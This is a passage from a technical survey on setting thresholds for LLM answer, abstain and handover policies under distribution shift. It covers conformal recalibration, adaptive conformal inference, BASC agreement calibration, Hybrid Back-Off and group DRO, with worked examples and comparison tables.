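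(0.4 × 2 + 1.6 × 12) / (0.4 × 100 + 1.6 × 100) = 10%.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, write that this kind of weighting requires that the relation between inputs and outcomes stay the same and that the developer know the ratio or estimate it very accurately.

Both conditions are hard to meet with language models. Changing the prompt breaks the first one. The questions stay the same, so every weight is 1 and the threshold doesn't move, even when the error rate nearly triples, as it did for Qwen3-4B. The second is difficult because almost every question is unique. A common approach is to train a classifier to tell old questions from new ones and derive the ratio from its output. But if the classifier separates them perfectly, no old question resembles the new ones, and reweighting the old questions doesn't help. A developer could instead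 use the ratio of scores, which is easier to estimate, but this assumes that an answer scored 0.8 is equally likely to be right on both tasks.

In the transfer from MMLU-Pro to ARC, weighting raised Llama's coverage from 28.8% to 37.8% without labelled ARC questions. Using 100 labelled ARC questions gave a coverage of 55.9%.

*Quantile matching*, the earlier remedy of setting a cut-off by rank, ignores the old labels and makes the policy act on a chosen share of cases. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh et al., 2026) applies it to agents that operate a computer. A small model starts each task and hands over to Claude Opus 5 if its activations resemble past failures more than past successes. The system checks once before the task starts and again after every step. If it is to hand over 50% of tasks in total and 20% at the start, the later checks must hand over (0.5 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 37.5%, of the remaining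 tasks. A single high score triggers a handover, so *LEASH* sets the later threshold from each reference task's highest score.

At equal handover rates, the system's success rate was 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points higher than with random handovers. But its thresholds come from reference tasks, so a new task with higher scores would trigger more handovers than planned. Setting the thresholds at quantiles of the new task's own scores would correct this.

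Quantile matching holds coverage constant but does not control the error rate. In the earlier example, 66% of answers were accepted when only 30% were right, so at least 55% of the accepted answers were wrong. The method makes more sense when the constraint is a budget, such as the number of cases staff can review in a day.

### With feedback during use

*Adaptive conformal inference*, from Gibbs and Candès, changes the threshold after every case. It was designed for prediction sets, which should contain the true answer with a chosen probability. The method sets each threshold from a quantile of past scores, as if the target error rate were αₜ, and then updates

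αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the real target, errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger. A success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, with no assumption of exchangeability. After T cases, the observed error rate differs from α by at most

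(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

If αₜ falls below zero, the method includes every possible answer, so it cannot miss and αₜ must rise again. This keeps αₜ above −γ. Since every miss lowers αₜ, this bound limits the number of misses beyond the target. If α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the method can make at most 21 more misses than the target allows, so its error rate after 1,000 cases is at most 12.1%.

With a larger step size, the threshold reacts faster but swings more. At γ = 0.05 the limit is 3 extra errors, but one miss cuts αₜ from 10% to 5.5%. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a later version that adapts to shifts of unknown and changing size.

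Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility. A fixed error level failed badly for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's error rate stayed within the range expected by chance. They plotted four stocks on which the fixed level clearly failed, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined.

The same argument works for a system that answers or abstains, provided that it abstains on every question when αₜ falls below zero. An error is then a wrong answer, and the limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions. If the system answers only 20% of questions, a 10% limit allows half of its answers to be wrong. The limit also applies to the average over time, so error rates of 2% on one task and 18% on another would meet it if both tasks were equally common. *When World Models Lie* (2026) states the guarantee only for the rule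 without clipping, so a developer who keeps αₜ within a fixed range, perhaps so that the system always answers something, loses the guarantee.

### When only reviewed cases give feedback

All of this assumes that the system learns the outcome of every answer it gives. Many learn outcomes only for the cases they send for review, which tend to be the doubtful ones. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), for example, the system uses a weaker verifier to decide whether to accept a response, reject it or send it to a stronger one, and it sees the stronger verifier's verdict only on the responses it sends.

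If a system counts every unreviewed answer as correct, each one raises αₜ and loosens the threshold, so fewer cases go to review and the system finds fewer errors. With the settings above and no reviews, αₜ would climb from 0.1 to 1 in 1,800 questions, however many answers were wrong. Updating only on reviewed cases doesn't solve the problem, because errors among low-scoring answers are weak evidence of how often high-scoring ones are wrong.

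Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, recommend checking a random sample of the cases that would otherwise go unchecked and weighting each observed outcome by the inverse of its chance of being checked. If the system reviews 5% of accepted answers, each error it finds counts as 20. The estimate is right on average but noisy. With 40 errors among 1,000 accepted answers, the reviews would find about two, and the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 28 errors. The weighting also requires a much smaller step size, because at γ = 0.005 a single error with a weight of 20 would take αₜ from 0.1 almost to zero.

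*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) studies classifiers that defer to an expert whose accuracy changes over time. The system gets data on the expert's accuracy only when it defers, so a system that rarely defers can also fail to detect improvements, such as a tired expert's recovery.

Their results also suggest that feedback may add little when a change is predictable. On image classification with a simulated expert, a policy that tracked time and past outcomes raised accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%. Without feedback, the policy still reached 93.3%, because it had learned in training when the expert would tire. Feedback helped more, by up to 0.58 points, when the expert's accuracy dropped in a way that training had not covered.

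Two systems for checking language models' outputs show that learning during use can save money. According to Samani and Atkeson, the method in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* reduced how often a Sudoku program checked proposed moves, while staying nearly as accurate as checking every move. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) extends the idea to a system that learns which of several cheap verifiers to use. This system was more accurate and cost less than the single-verifier method on mathematics, logic and factual tasks. Its accuracy and cost are guaranteed to approach those of the best single verifier in the pool, but that verifier could still be a poor one on a new task.

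### Agreement as a substitute for labels

BASC, from Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, calibrates confidence without labels:

1. The model answers each of a few hundred unlabelled questions twice.
2. The system records a confidence score for the first answer and whether the second agrees with it.
3. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function from the score to the rate of agreement.
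4. In use, the model answers once and the function converts its score.

If 200 questions have first answers with scores near 0.9, and the second answer matches the first on 130 of them, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.65. One comparison is a noisy measure for a single question, but the noise averages out over many questions with similar scores.

BASC guarantees that the new scores approach the true rate of agreement as the number of questions grows, but halving the error bound takes about 64 times as many questions. The guarantee doesn't cover correctness, so a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer will get a high score, a weakness BASC shares with CES.

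BASC cut the average calibration error of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069 when the calibration and test questions came from the same dataset. A version trained on correctness labels reached 0.051. Zollo and colleagues also calibrated on one dataset or group of languages and tested on another, using nothing from the new task. The learned score in the last column comes from a classifier that predicts agreement from the model's activations.

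| Change | Token probabilities | BASC on token probabilities | BASC with a learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between groups of languages | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Between mathematics datasets | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| Between question-answering datasets | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |

The guarantee no longer holds when the task changes, but calibration still improved in most cases. Recalibrating token probabilities on one mathematics dataset and then using them on another was worse than leaving them unchanged. These changes of task are fairly small, since no test moved from mathematics to general questions. If a developer has unlabelled questions from the new task, it makes sense to calibrate on those.

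### Backing off when a query looks unfamiliar

Another approach is to trust a trained policy less as queries move away from its training data. Stacey and colleagues tested this with Hybrid Back-Off, which combines a probe with the probability the model assigned to its whole answer. It measures how far the activations lie from the training examples and ranks that distance among the training distances. Let R be this rank, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The answer probability gets the weight

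R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, and 1 otherwise,

and the probe gets the rest. At R = 0.2, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Beyond the middle of the training distances, the method ignores the probe completely. The table gives the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) on short answers.

| Model | Training data | Probe | Answer probability | Hybrid Back-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
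| Llama-3.1-8B | Test dataset left out | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Same dataset | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Test dataset left out | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Different task | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Hybrid Back-Off kept the probe's advantage on familiar data and avoided the probe's collapse on other data. On a different task, it only matched the answer probability, because that was the only score it still used. On long answers, where the answer probability was no better than chance, Hybrid Back-Off was near chance after every shift, and on familiar data it was worse than the probe.

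The method needs a set of questions from the new task before it can score any of them, because it combines ranks computed over the whole test set rather than raw scores. A developer would also still have to choose a threshold, which PRR does not test.

A router can back off to a constant policy in the same way, by sending every unfamiliar query to the best single model. On SPROUT, the nearest-neighbour router beat that model by 2.3 points on familiar families and lost by 4.1 points on held-out ones. Suppose a detector flags 90% of queries from new families and 10% from familiar ones, and in each group the flagged queries are typical of the rest. The gain on familiar families would then fall to 2.1 points and the loss on new ones to 0.4. The router would be worth using as long as fewer than 83% of queries came from new families, compared with 36% without the detector.

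The 90% detection rate is the weak point because a developer cannot measure it for a task that nobody has seen, although they can set the false-alarm rate on familiar queries. Some harmful changes, such as the change of answer format between MMLU and GSM8K, also leave queries looking familiar.

The constant policy must also be reasonable for the new task. Always searching, for example, would have been a poor choice on Plancraft. A system could avoid having to choose one policy by running several and keeping the best result, but only if it can check results before it acts.

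### Training for the worst group

The last remedy changes the training instead of the finished policy. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a small group of difficult ones has little influence. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, divides the training data into known groups and minimises the highest group loss:

minimise max(L₁, …, L_G),

where L_g is the average loss on group g. In practice, training gives more weight to whichever groups currently have the highest loss.

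Suppose ordinary training gives error rates of 4%, 6% and 20% on three groups, and group DRO gives 10%, 11% and 12%. Group DRO has the higher average over the groups, 11% instead of 10%. But on a new task that mixes the same three groups in any proportions, its error rate would be at most 12%, compared with up to 20% for ordinary training, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

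The bound does not cover a fourth group. If the new task contains questions unlike those in the three groups, or harder versions of them, the error rate could be 40% under either method. The bound also requires that each group's error rate be no higher on new examples. A large model can often fit every training group almost perfectly, and the training losses then do not show which group will do worst.

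Separate thresholds for each group follow the same logic. Salem and colleagues used another model's scores to define question difficulty and tested Qwen3-4B on a higher proportion of hard questions. Setting one threshold per difficulty level cut the share of trials in which the model exceeded the error limit from 31% to 2%. The test kept the difficulty levels used to set the thresholds and changed only the proportion of questions at each level.

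Tests on new groups have been less encouraging. In DomainBed, Group DRO, with each training domain as a group, was among the specialised methods that did not beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Those tests used image classifiers, so the result may not carry over exactly to routers or stopping rules, but it is consistent with the mathematics.

### Requirements and limits

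| Method | Needs from the new task | Guarantee | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Labelled answers, at least 59 of them accepted for a 5% error limit | Error below the limit, with chosen confidence | The policy rarely accepts, labels are lenient, or the score ranks badly |
| Density-ratio weighting | Unlabelled questions | Same as recalibration, if the ratio is right and outcomes depend on inputs as before | The model or prompt changes, or the tasks barely overlap |
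| Quantile matching | Unlabelled questions | Approximate coverage | Accuracy falls |
| Adaptive conformal inference | The outcome of every answer given | Average error over time | Only reviewed cases give feedback, or each task needs its own limit |
| BASC | Ideally, unlabelled questions with two answers each | Calibration to agreement, without a shift | The model repeats wrong answers |
| Hybrid Back-Off | A batch of unlabelled questions and the model's answers | None | The answer probability is uninformative, as on long answers |
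| Fallback to a constant policy | Nothing | None, unless the detection rate is known | New queries look familiar, or the constant policy is poor |
| Group DRO | Nothing, but training data needs group labels | Worst-group error on any mixture of known groups, if it holds on new examples | The task contains a new group |
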